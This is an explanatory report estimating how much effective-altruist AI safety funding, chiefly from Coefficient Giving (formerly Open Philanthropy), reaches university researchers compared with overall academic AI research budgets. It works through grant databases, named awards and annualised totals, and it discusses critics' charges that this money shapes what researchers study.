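# How large are effective-altruist AI safety grants compared with all funding for academic AI research?

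## The charge, and how university AI research is paid for

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. In the early years, that mostly meant charities fighting global poverty, with malaria nets as the usual example. Some of the movement's donors have since given priority to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Their grants to reduce those risks, called safety grants here, go to nonprofits, think tanks, student groups and university researchers. Critics hold that this money has shifted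 university AI research towards catastrophic risk and away from the harms that AI systems already cause. Whether it could have done so depends partly on the size of the grants and on what else pays for the research.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the main effective-altruist funder, meaning a grantmaker whose money or staff come largely from the movement. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune supplied most of the roughly $7 billion it has directed to all causes since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), although Coefficient Giving (2025) now presents itself as an adviser to several major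 donors. The "effective-altruist" label fits a little loosely. The founders and early staff sympathised with the movement, but the chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that the movement's name now has "a lot of baggage".

### The charge

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, made the charge in WIRED in 2022. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argues that research priorities follow funding, and that effective altruism has shaped the AI research agenda in a way that feeds a race to build harmful systems. One of her examples is $100,000 in paper awards at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

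According to the announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the workshop's organisers offered half the prize money for best papers and the other $50,000 to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about that risk. Eligible topics included robustness to adversaries, anomaly detection and cyberdefence, which many machine-learning researchers already studied for other reasons. A researcher could therefore keep the same experiments, add a discussion of existential risk and compete for a prize. This is fair evidence for Gebru's mechanism, though it concerns how researchers frame their work more than what they work on.

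The prize is weaker evidence about university budgets. Four members of Oxford's computer science department won a best-paper award for a method to keep an AI agent from causing side effects while it completes a task, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Prize money of this sort normally goes to the authors, so it may never show up in a count of grants to universities. The organisers also named no sponsor in their announcement.

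In July 2023 the Washington Post gave a much bigger number, in a report that the Anchorage Daily News carried as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It said that Open Philanthropy alone had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. This is a running total, not a yearly sum, and it covers think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions and scholarships as well as research funding. The only university grant for which the Post gave an amount was more than $1.5 million, about 0.3% of the half billion, for two Stanford professors to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research.

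Much of the report concerned students. A new Open Philanthropy fellowship offered undergraduate leaders of campus groups a yearly stipend of up to $80,000 and another $14,500 towards health insurance. It also covered up to $100,000 of a group's yearly expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. The founder of Stanford's group wrote in his plan that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". If that approach was typical, some of the influence reached students without going through professors, and a total of laboratory grants would not include it.

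Gebru told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that the theoretical risks had not been getting enough attention from others. An employee of the funder wrote in the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that they hoped today's students would become "tomorrow's researchers, governance experts, and advocates for safer systems". So the funder does not deny wanting to change what people work on. The disagreement is over whether the neglected subject was worth promoting and whether other subjects lost out.

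Other critics describe different routes to influence:

- **Early recruitment.** Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that reaching students early was "a smart move", because views formed then stay in place for a long time. The report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), mostly concerns congressional staff and think tanks.
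- **Borrowed prestige.** Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, argues that billionaires who fund institutes at places like Cambridge gain intellectual credibility for longtermism, the view that safeguarding humanity's far future should come first. She wants private money out of education altogether. The largest gift she cites, however, $650 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, went to the Future of Life Institute, which is not part of a university.
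- **Belief in artificial general intelligence.** Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge in a 2024 paper to a family of futurist ideologies, effective altruism among them. In the summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, billionaires have given this family tens of billions of dollars and so motivated research aimed at general-purpose, human-level AI.

The tens of billions cannot be used as an estimate of safety grants, because the donors counted include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said publicly that fears of rogue AI were hype that would hold the technology back.

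By contrast, Jacob Davis complains in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that AI safety money mostly circulates within the movement, through its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. To the extent that Davis is right, less of it reaches ordinary university laboratories, and the charge that it bends academic research is harder to support on the basis of money alone.

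### The reply about size

The usual reply is that the sums are tiny compared with public and corporate money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that donors once put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI, largely through university labs, but that billions from companies and venture capitalists now dwarf those gifts. It also reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train a single model, which is about a thousand times the workshop's prize pool.

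Corporate AI spending is a poor comparison because a company's training run is not academic research, and professors cannot apply for a share of it. The relevant total is what universities have available for AI research, including any corporate money that reaches them, and it is far smaller.

The size of a funder's grants may also be a poor measure of its influence. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, told the Chronicle that a funder who fills crucial gaps does not "need as much money as the big dogs to be effective". He has an interest in believing this, but if philanthropists think small, well-placed sums can change a field, it is reasonable for their critics to think so too.

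### Who pays for a university AI lab

A typical lab consists of a professor, several doctoral students and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher, and its money comes from several sources. In the United States, the university usually pays the professor's salary for the nine-month academic year from tuition, endowment income and, at public universities, state funds. That salary does not depend on the professor's research topic. Research grants often cover the professor's summer salary. They also fund most of the people who run the experiments, including by paying doctoral students' stipends and tuition.

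Federal agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the research arms of the Defense Department award grants for proposed projects, commonly for three to five years. The legal recipient is the university, not the professor. The Good Science Project's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* makes this point because many faculty misunderstand the system. A professor has some room to follow a surprising result but cannot spend a robotics grant on unrelated research.

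Companies pay by gift or by contract. A gift usually supports a named professor's work with no promised product, so it is some of the most flexible money a department receives. A research contract sets out a project and often includes terms on intellectual property. Either can influence research even if the company gives no instructions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a study of computer science faculty at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley, found that 58% of those working on AI ethics looked to large technology companies for money. It describes how applicants adjust their work to suit a funder's views even when the funder doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. Gebru attributes the same mechanism to effective-altruist donors, who as a group have much less money than these companies.

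Foundations mostly make project grants, with terms that range from a tight work plan to general support for a research centre. Governments, companies and foundations also fund fellowships, which pay the student directly. A student with a fellowship costs the professor little and can more easily pursue their own topic, which is one reason money for students can matter out of proportion to its size.

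A lab may also get computing time, either as hours on a university or government cluster or as credits from a cloud company. This in-kind support is hard to value because a credit's list price can be well above what it costs the company to provide. It also matters more in AI than in most subjects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* put the hardware for training a frontier model in 2025 at more than 100,000 specialised chips. University labs cannot buy that many, so they study smaller models or rely on whatever access companies allow.

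### What one grant looks like in the accounts

Funders and universities record the same money in different ways. Suppose that in July 2026 a foundation promises a lab $330,000 to support a doctoral student for three years. The award is the full $330,000, and a grants database will normally list it under July 2026. Open Philanthropy's entry for *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development* (2022), for example, gives one amount, $15,524, and one date.

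The budget is the plan for spending the money, say $110,000 a year. Expenditure is what the university actually spends, which might be $66,000 in the first year if the student arrives late. Someone who asks what the foundation gave the lab "this year" could get any of the three figures, and the largest is five times the smallest.

Part of each figure goes to indirect costs, or overhead, which is the share a university takes for buildings and administration. The rest pays for direct costs, such as the student's stipend. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs. At that limit, the $330,000 includes $300,000 for the research and $30,000 for overhead.

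Federal funders generally pay more overhead. The National Institutes of Health, the US agency for medical research, spent about $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overhead in fiscal 2023, or about 35 cents of overhead per dollar of research (NIH 2025). (The agency tried to cap the rate at 15 cents in February 2025, but a court blocked the cap, according to NAFSA's *NIH Caps Indirect Costs*.) At the 2023 ratio, $300,000 of research would need an award of about $404,000, or 22% more than the foundation paid. The gap will vary, because rates differ between universities and these figures are for medical research rather than computer science. But comparing awards at face value will tend to somewhat understate how much research safety grants pay for.

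When a foundation's grant doesn't cover a project's full overhead, the university has to find the rest elsewhere, so in effect it subsidises the foundation's project. The Ford Foundation, which also had a 10% policy, admitted in a statement reproduced by the University of California that funders push grantees to submit proposals that leave out the actual costs.

### Three different shares

The dispute over size conflates three questions whose answers can differ widely. Suppose a department's AI groups spend $20 million a year, and $600,000 of that comes from a safety grant. The grant then provides 3% of all their funding.

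But most of the $20 million is already committed to students halfway through a thesis and federal projects with two years left to run. Suppose researchers can still choose the topic for only $3 million, through new applications and flexible gifts. The safety grant is 20% of that. If the department has only one group working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and that group spends $1 million a year including the grant, the safety funder pays for 60% of the department's interpretability research.

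The share of all funding is the easiest to estimate, and the "tiny sums" reply is about this share. It is little help in predicting what a professor with one free place for a student will apply for. The share of redirectable money is more relevant to that decision but hard to measure, and the total should probably include the professor's own time. A tenured professor can turn to a new topic without asking any funder, so counting that time makes the safety funder's share smaller than the grant figures alone imply.

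The critics' case looks strongest when effective-altruist funding is measured as a share of a single subfield. Federal agencies have a limited appetite for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and donors with ties to effective altruism dominate the AI safety field, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. But the share depends on how the subfield is defined, and under a narrow enough definition a single grant would account for all of it. A high share also does not show that other research shrank, since the grants may have paid for work that nobody would otherwise have done. Gebru's claim is about the direction of AI research in general, but her workshop example comes from a subfield that, as far as the organisers knew, had never had a workshop at a top conference that explicitly discussed existential risk.

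## Total giving by effective-altruist AI safety funders

Effective-altruist funders gave AI safety a few million dollars a year around 2015 and will probably give well over $1 billion in 2026. No source covers the whole period, so a yearly series has to combine estimates that count different things. Some of the apparent growth comes from these differences.

### A yearly series

The earliest figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014, almost all of this work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some sort of AI safety programme. The totals include safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, counted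 at roughly $300,000 each, so they cover more than philanthropy. They exclude computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as verification, for reasons other than reducing existential risk.

Effective-altruist donors gave about $40 million to AI safety in 2019, according to the most commonly cited estimate. It comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which describes its figures as extremely rough. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million in 2023, according to a count from its grants database.

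Coefficient Giving published the recent figures itself in September 2026. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the funder's commitments for 2024 and 2025 and says that it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of AI safety organisations, whoever paid |
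| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same, plus company teams |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast (a later compilation gives about $9 million) |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Giving by effective-altruist donors |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
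| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as expected in September |

### Why the figures disagree

The change in categories could account for much of the apparent rise in the main funder's giving, which almost quadruples in the table between 2023 and 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, says that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. That is about 9% more than the $46 million for 2023, though the comparison is also imperfect because the 2023 count includes a training programme and a group that tracks AI trends. Still, the $50 million figure suggests that well over half of the $168 million for 2024 went to things other than technical research.

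Security includes work to protect AI models from theft. Fieldbuilding means courses, fellowships, events and student groups that bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving's totals probably include some policy-related work, but they may leave out a separate stream of policy grants. Its announcement doesn't list policy among the categories in the totals, but does describe a grant that the head of its AI governance and policy programme helped to recommend.

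In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen sort the funder's work into visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards (technical and policy protections) and capacity (people and institutions). None of these categories shows what kind of institution received the money. A professor who builds a test of hacking ability falls under visibility, one who studies interpretability falls under safeguards, and a doctoral scholarship falls under capacity, but nonprofits and think tanks also receive grants in all three categories.

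Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform that funds safety projects, adds up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for 2025. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund lists 43 worth $85.0 million. Together they come to $409.3 million, $58 million more than the $351 million total that Coefficient Giving reports.

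Judging by its name, the second fund covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants probably have nothing to do with AI. However, the first fund alone falls $27 million short of the stated total, so Coefficient Giving is presumably also counting part of the second list, or grants that it hasn't published. Totals for past years also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the second fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because the funder re-dated or reclassified some grants.

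Late and missing entries are a bigger problem for the current year. In autumn 2026, the two lists showed about $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. Manifund found that the lists omitted three grants totaling more than $240 million that Coefficient Giving had announced itself. A reader of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggested that the database was already missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. A researcher who searches the database for university grants will miss some of those too.

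The database also generally leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, according to Berger. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) puts their contribution at more than $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI staff expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, and more from dozens of other donors. The headline figure for 2026 may therefore understate all the money that Coefficient Giving influences.

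The 2026 total is too high as a measure of what safety researchers will spend that year, because Coefficient Giving counts whole awards rather than yearly spending. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work took place. It assumed that researchers who won grants from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because universities take months to release funds. The same method would move much of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total to 2027 and later years. The gap between awards and spending is widest when giving grows quickly, as it is now.

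Bigger databases also have these problems. Manifund (2026) also runs Trace, which tracks about $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. AI software assigned most of Trace's cause labels, and Trace uses best guesses where funders don't report their donations. It can itemise only 9% of one fund's estimated $47 million in lifetime giving.

### Which funders count as effective-altruist

The total also depends on which funders besides Coefficient Giving are counted. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, define a sector by its aim of reducing extreme risks from AI through private philanthropy. They trace its culture to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future, and to the rationalist community that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Effective altruism became an important influence only in the 2010s. The investor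 Peter Thiel, whom few people would now call an effective altruist, was the institute's lead donor when DeepMind was getting started.

Someone who objects to research on AI catastrophe in general could reasonably count that whole sector. Gebru's charge is specifically about effective altruism, so the relevant list of funders is shorter.

Three other funders clearly belong on it:

- **Longview Philanthropy** advises wealthy donors and directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure.
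- **The Long-Term Future Fund** began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It gave about $5–6 million a year until 2024, not all of it for AI, and closed in August 2026. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.
- **The FTX Future Fund**, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations.

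The loss of expected money was much greater than the sums FTX paid out. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimated that expected funding for long-term causes fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Totals that include pledges from 2022 therefore overstate what researchers received.

It is less clear whether to count the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides much of its money, and his priorities include legal limits on AI development. The fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, mostly but not entirely for AI. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. It seems sensible to include the fund, along with smaller funders that share donors or advisers with the core group.

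The Future of Life Institute is more clearly borderline. It works on the same risks, and it passed some of Open Philanthropy's early money on to an academic centre. But the best-known gifts to it came from Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, and its 2025 grants included $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company. Its grants that year totalled only $7.1 million, so leaving it out hardly changes the yearly total. The institute matters more for universities. AI Impacts found in early 2017 that most of the funding for academic technical research on AI safety came through it. It has since also funded doctoral students, through a fellowship that is now paused.

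The OpenAI Foundation, funded by its stake in OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, fund AI safety but are not effective-altruist funders in this sense. The figures in the table below come from Coefficient Giving for its own row and from Manifund for the others.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Core |
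| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Core |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | Core |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Close |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Close |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Close |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Close |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Close |
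| Future of Life Institute | $7 million | No estimate | Borderline |

The core funders gave about $412 million in 2025. Including the close funders, the total was nearly $500 million, and Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of it. The wider group's total for 2026 is roughly $1.5 billion. Both totals count some dollars twice because these funders give to each other. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and that fund has put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons.

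The 2026 figures are also much less certain than those for 2025. Macroscopic's figure includes animal welfare and other causes. Longview's comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for Longview by doubling the increase in a running total on its website between the end of 2025 and June. Because the Longview estimate changed by $150 million within a few months, we can't calculate a precise growth rate.

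The one published estimate for all donors together is higher than the total for the funders listed here. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security. The main funders listed here gave less than $250 million between them in 2024. Part of the difference may come from donors who publish nothing and from policy grants outside the $168 million. The multiple of 20 may also be imprecise.

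### Where the 2026 money goes

The largest grants Coefficient Giving has announced this year went to organisations outside universities. It approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Redwood Research, which studies AI control (safety measures meant to work even if a model tries to get round them), will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four.

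These three grants total about $300 million, equal to nearly half of the expected increase between 2025 and 2026. Kairos, which trains people for AI safety work, has raised another $50 million from the same funder to cover two years.

A research group can grow without a university, as Timaeus did. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 from several of the platform's regrantors, who choose where to send other donors' money. It later merged with Resolution and so shares in the $160 million.

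The remaining $700 million or so could include many smaller grants to universities, since a funder is likely to publicise its biggest grants. The $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute may also end up paying people who hold university posts. But the funder's stated strategy favours independent organisations. According to its recruitment post, staff have shifted towards finding founders for new projects and closed a call for proposals to make time for this. In September the funder invited people to start new AI safety organisations, with funding that can exceed $200 million for those that grow, far more than a small university research group could easily spend. It also encourages existing grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries.

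Berger and Oehlsen say the same funder concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training in its early years. Universities probably received a much larger share of safety money then. AI Impacts describes the field in 2014 as split roughly evenly between the Oxford institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would mean around $0.9 million went to a university. If universities received only 5% of $1 billion in 2026, they would get $50 million. Their share would have fallen from about half to 5% while their money grew more than fiftyfold, and neither change would be visible from the yearly totals alone. Even the 2014 figure is a poor guide to funding for computer science departments, because the Oxford institute mainly studied humanity's long-run strategy and did limited technical work.

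## The part that reaches universities, and how to count it

Effective-altruist AI safety grants to universities probably totaled between $9 million and $41 million in 2025, with about $20 million a reasonable single estimate. No funder publishes this total, so it has to be estimated by adding up individual grants, most of them from Coefficient Giving. Much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the grant lists and from a single call for proposals, worth about $40 million, whose recipients are mostly unknown.

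### The largest university grants

The best-known recipient is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy funded its launch under the computer scientist Stuart Russell with $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. In January 2021, it made a second five-year grant to expand CHAI's research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists this grant at $11,955,246, after a revision in April 2024, though people often put it at $11 million.

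Neil Thompson's lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which models trends in AI and computing and their effects, has received about $20.3 million, compared with $17.5 million for CHAI's two grants. After an initial grant of $550,688, the lab received $13,277,348 over four years, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)* lists a second four-year grant of $2,911,324. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a further gift of $3.6 million, which is included in the total, without stating a period.

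Other grants supported single professors or small teams. Percy Liang at Stanford received $1.5 million over three years, partly to "help to build a pipeline for younger researchers", according to *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* on Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's grant descriptions. In May 2025, Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley received $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing resources, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. In December 2024, the University of Texas at Austin received $885,000 over two years for safety research and fieldbuilding, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*.

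The grants that reached the most universities came in April 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for alignment projects that worked with deep-learning systems. Its announcement, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, names 24 recipients, 19 of whom worked at 17 universities. Of the other five, four are listed without an institution and one worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The projects' topics included forecasting AI risks, improving human feedback and making AI systems truthful. The announcement doesn't give individual amounts or the length of the grants.

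There are also many smaller awards. Open Philanthropy lists $342,645 for Lionel Levine's alignment research at Cornell, $596,200 for a Yale project on how persuasive language models are, and grants of $133,402 to the University of California, Santa Barbara, and $74,132 to the University of Minnesota. A later grant of $562,128 supports David Bau's interpretability research at Northeastern University. These five grants total $1.7 million, about a seventh of the 2021 CHAI grant. Omitting one of them would hardly change the estimate, but omitting several dozen grants of this size would.

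### From awards to yearly amounts

A sum of these awards would be a running total, like the Washington Post's half billion dollars. To get a yearly amount, multiply each grant's total by the fraction that reaches a university, then divide by the number of years the grant covers:

*yearly amount = total × fraction reaching a university ÷ years*

The 2021 CHAI grant went entirely to Berkeley, so it comes to $11,955,246 × 1 ÷ 5, or about $2.4 million a year.

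Estimating how much universities received per year from the deep-learning round requires guessing their share of the money and the length of the grants. If all 24 recipients got equal amounts, universities received 19/24 of the money, or 79%. Two years is a plausible length, because Bau's later grant of $562,128 covered two years and is close to the round's average of about $602,000 per recipient. On those assumptions, universities received $5.7 million a year. If they received only half the money and the grants lasted four years, the figure would be $1.8 million a year.

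The 2025 call for technical safety research requires more guesswork. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and possibly much more if it received enough good applications (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Professors could ask for project money or a start-up package for a new lab, but nonprofits and people who wanted to found a nonprofit could also apply.

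Few of the call's university awards can be traced. Huan Sun at Ohio State won two grants through it, according to a university notice reposted by the grants-search site Granted AI. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* puts the funder's total awards to Ohio State faculty at over $800,000. Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton, both in Canada, received $412,500 over two years, according to University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Even if all of this money came from the call, it would be only about 3% of the $40 million.

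The table below assumes that universities received half of the call's money and that the grants last two years. Each increase of ten percentage points in the universities' share would add $2 million a year. The funder expected each project to last up to two years, so the yearly amount could be higher and the funding could end sooner.

| Grant | Total | Fraction to universities | Years | Yearly amount |
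|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley (2021) | $11.96 million | All | 5 | $2.39 million |
| Percy Liang, Stanford (2021) | $1.50 million | All | 3 | $0.50 million |
| Neil Thompson, MIT (2022) | $13.28 million | All | 4 | $3.32 million |
| Deep-learning round (2022) | $14.46 million | 19/24 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | $5.72 million |
| Neil Thompson, MIT (2023) | $2.91 million | All | 4 | $0.73 million |
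| UT Austin (December 2024) | $0.89 million | All | 2 | $0.44 million |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley (2025) | $2.59 million | All | 3 | $0.86 million |
| Technical call (2025) | About $40 million | Half (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | $10 million |

The next table totals the same eight items by year in two ways. The first column of amounts counts each award in full in the year the funder made it. The second spreads each award evenly from that year onwards, except the UT Austin gift, which starts in 2025 because it came in December.

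| Year | Whole awards | Annualised |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 2022 | $24.7 million | $11.9 million |
| 2023 | $2.9 million | $12.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.9 million | $6.4 million |
| 2025 | $22.6 million | $17.7 million |
| 2026 | None | $12.0 million |

Annualised university funding rose slightly in 2023 because labs were still spending grants from 2021 and 2022, whereas the total value of whole awards fell by 88%. Whole-award totals also vary so much that people can pick a year to suit their argument. A critic could correctly cite $24.7 million for 2022, and a defender $0.9 million for 2024.

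Spreading a grant evenly across its years only approximates what a lab spends. Steinhardt's group might buy most of its computing in the first year, while a professor who must recruit doctoral students may spend little until the second. These errors partly cancel across many grants, but they can matter in the estimate for a single year.

### Gaps and changes in the grant lists

The university amount is too low because the public lists omit some grants, but it is hard to say by how much. The largest grants known to be missing went to Resolution and Redwood Research, which are outside universities, so universities may have received a smaller share of the unlisted money than of the listed money.

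Some university grants are on the lists but easy to miss. A list that Open Philanthropy published in early 2025 gives no amount for a grant to UT Austin on AI safety and computational complexity, so a spreadsheet total would probably count it as zero. The $885,000 gift to the same university is listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks" rather than the funder's AI category. Two other grants support the work of Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The university received $615,000 for his research on AI audits, which Open Philanthropy describes as a two-year gift, and Kang himself received $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks. A search by university would find only the first grant, which is less than half of the money for his work, though some of the second may not pass through Illinois.

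Copies of the database introduce further errors. Longterm Wiki lists only two grants to Stanford, the 2021 Liang grant and a stipend of about $22,000. It omits a 2017 grant to Liang, even though its entry for the 2021 grant mentions the earlier one.

The funder also changes amounts after the award, sometimes by a lot:

- Open Philanthropy first listed a grant for CHAI interns at $500,000 over two years. After a revision in May 2025 it was $1,050,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.
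- A grant to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for alignment projects was $2.4 million when Open Philanthropy first described it. What is apparently the same grant fell to $680,000 in September 2025, as Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* shows.
- Thompson's first MIT grant is still $275,344 in Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research*, but exactly twice that, $550,688, in a version that Open Philanthropy updated in October 2021.

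These revisions go in both directions, so they don't obviously bias the estimate. But because of them, two careful researchers can get different totals if they use different copies of the database, or use it a year apart.

Re-dated and back-dated entries mostly move money between years. The Long-Term Future Fund's public total for the year rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks of October 2026, because the fund added seven grants from the first quarter. According to Manifund, the fund's own payout chart showed $1.52 million. Totals for recent years therefore tend to be too low at first. Annualising reduces the error from a wrong date. If the funder moved the 2021 CHAI grant back one month, to December 2020, a count of whole awards would shift $12 million from 2021 to 2020, but the annualised series would shift only $2.4 million, from 2025 to 2020.

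### Money that passes through other organisations

Some of CHAI's support has gone to a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), rather than to Berkeley. BERI has used Open Philanthropy's money to employ people and buy equipment for CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster and hire a part-time administrator for it. Part of an earlier $705,000 grant paid for machine-learning researchers whom BERI had hired, according to Open Philanthropy. Together with the internship grant, these grants total about $2.9 million, which would add 16% to CHAI's two direct grants. BERI received at least two other grants before these.

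Leaving out this $2.9 million understates the resources available to CHAI's researchers. But if BERI owns the cluster and pays the staff, Berkeley has no reason to report the cost as its own R&D spending. Including the money in the safety grants and dividing by universities' reported spending would then overstate the funder's share, because the money would be in the numerator but not the denominator.

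Sometimes a single award covers both a university and an intermediary. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* describes two grants to Chicago and BERI totalling $380,800, and lists $244,728 next to the university's name. These figures suggest that 64% of the money goes to the university, but the funder updated the amount in August 2025, so they may come from different versions of the award.

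Regrants can make a count too low or too high. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million for grants to academics and independent researchers, including Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. Counting only direct grants to universities would miss Tomlin's award, while counting both the $12 million and the awards FAR.AI made from it would include the same dollars twice. The safest method is to count money only at its final recipient, which here requires a full list of recipients and amounts.

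The 2025 call has the same problem on a smaller scale. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant from that call to Redwood Research for technical safety projects with outside researchers. Those researchers may well include professors, but the recipient is a nonprofit.

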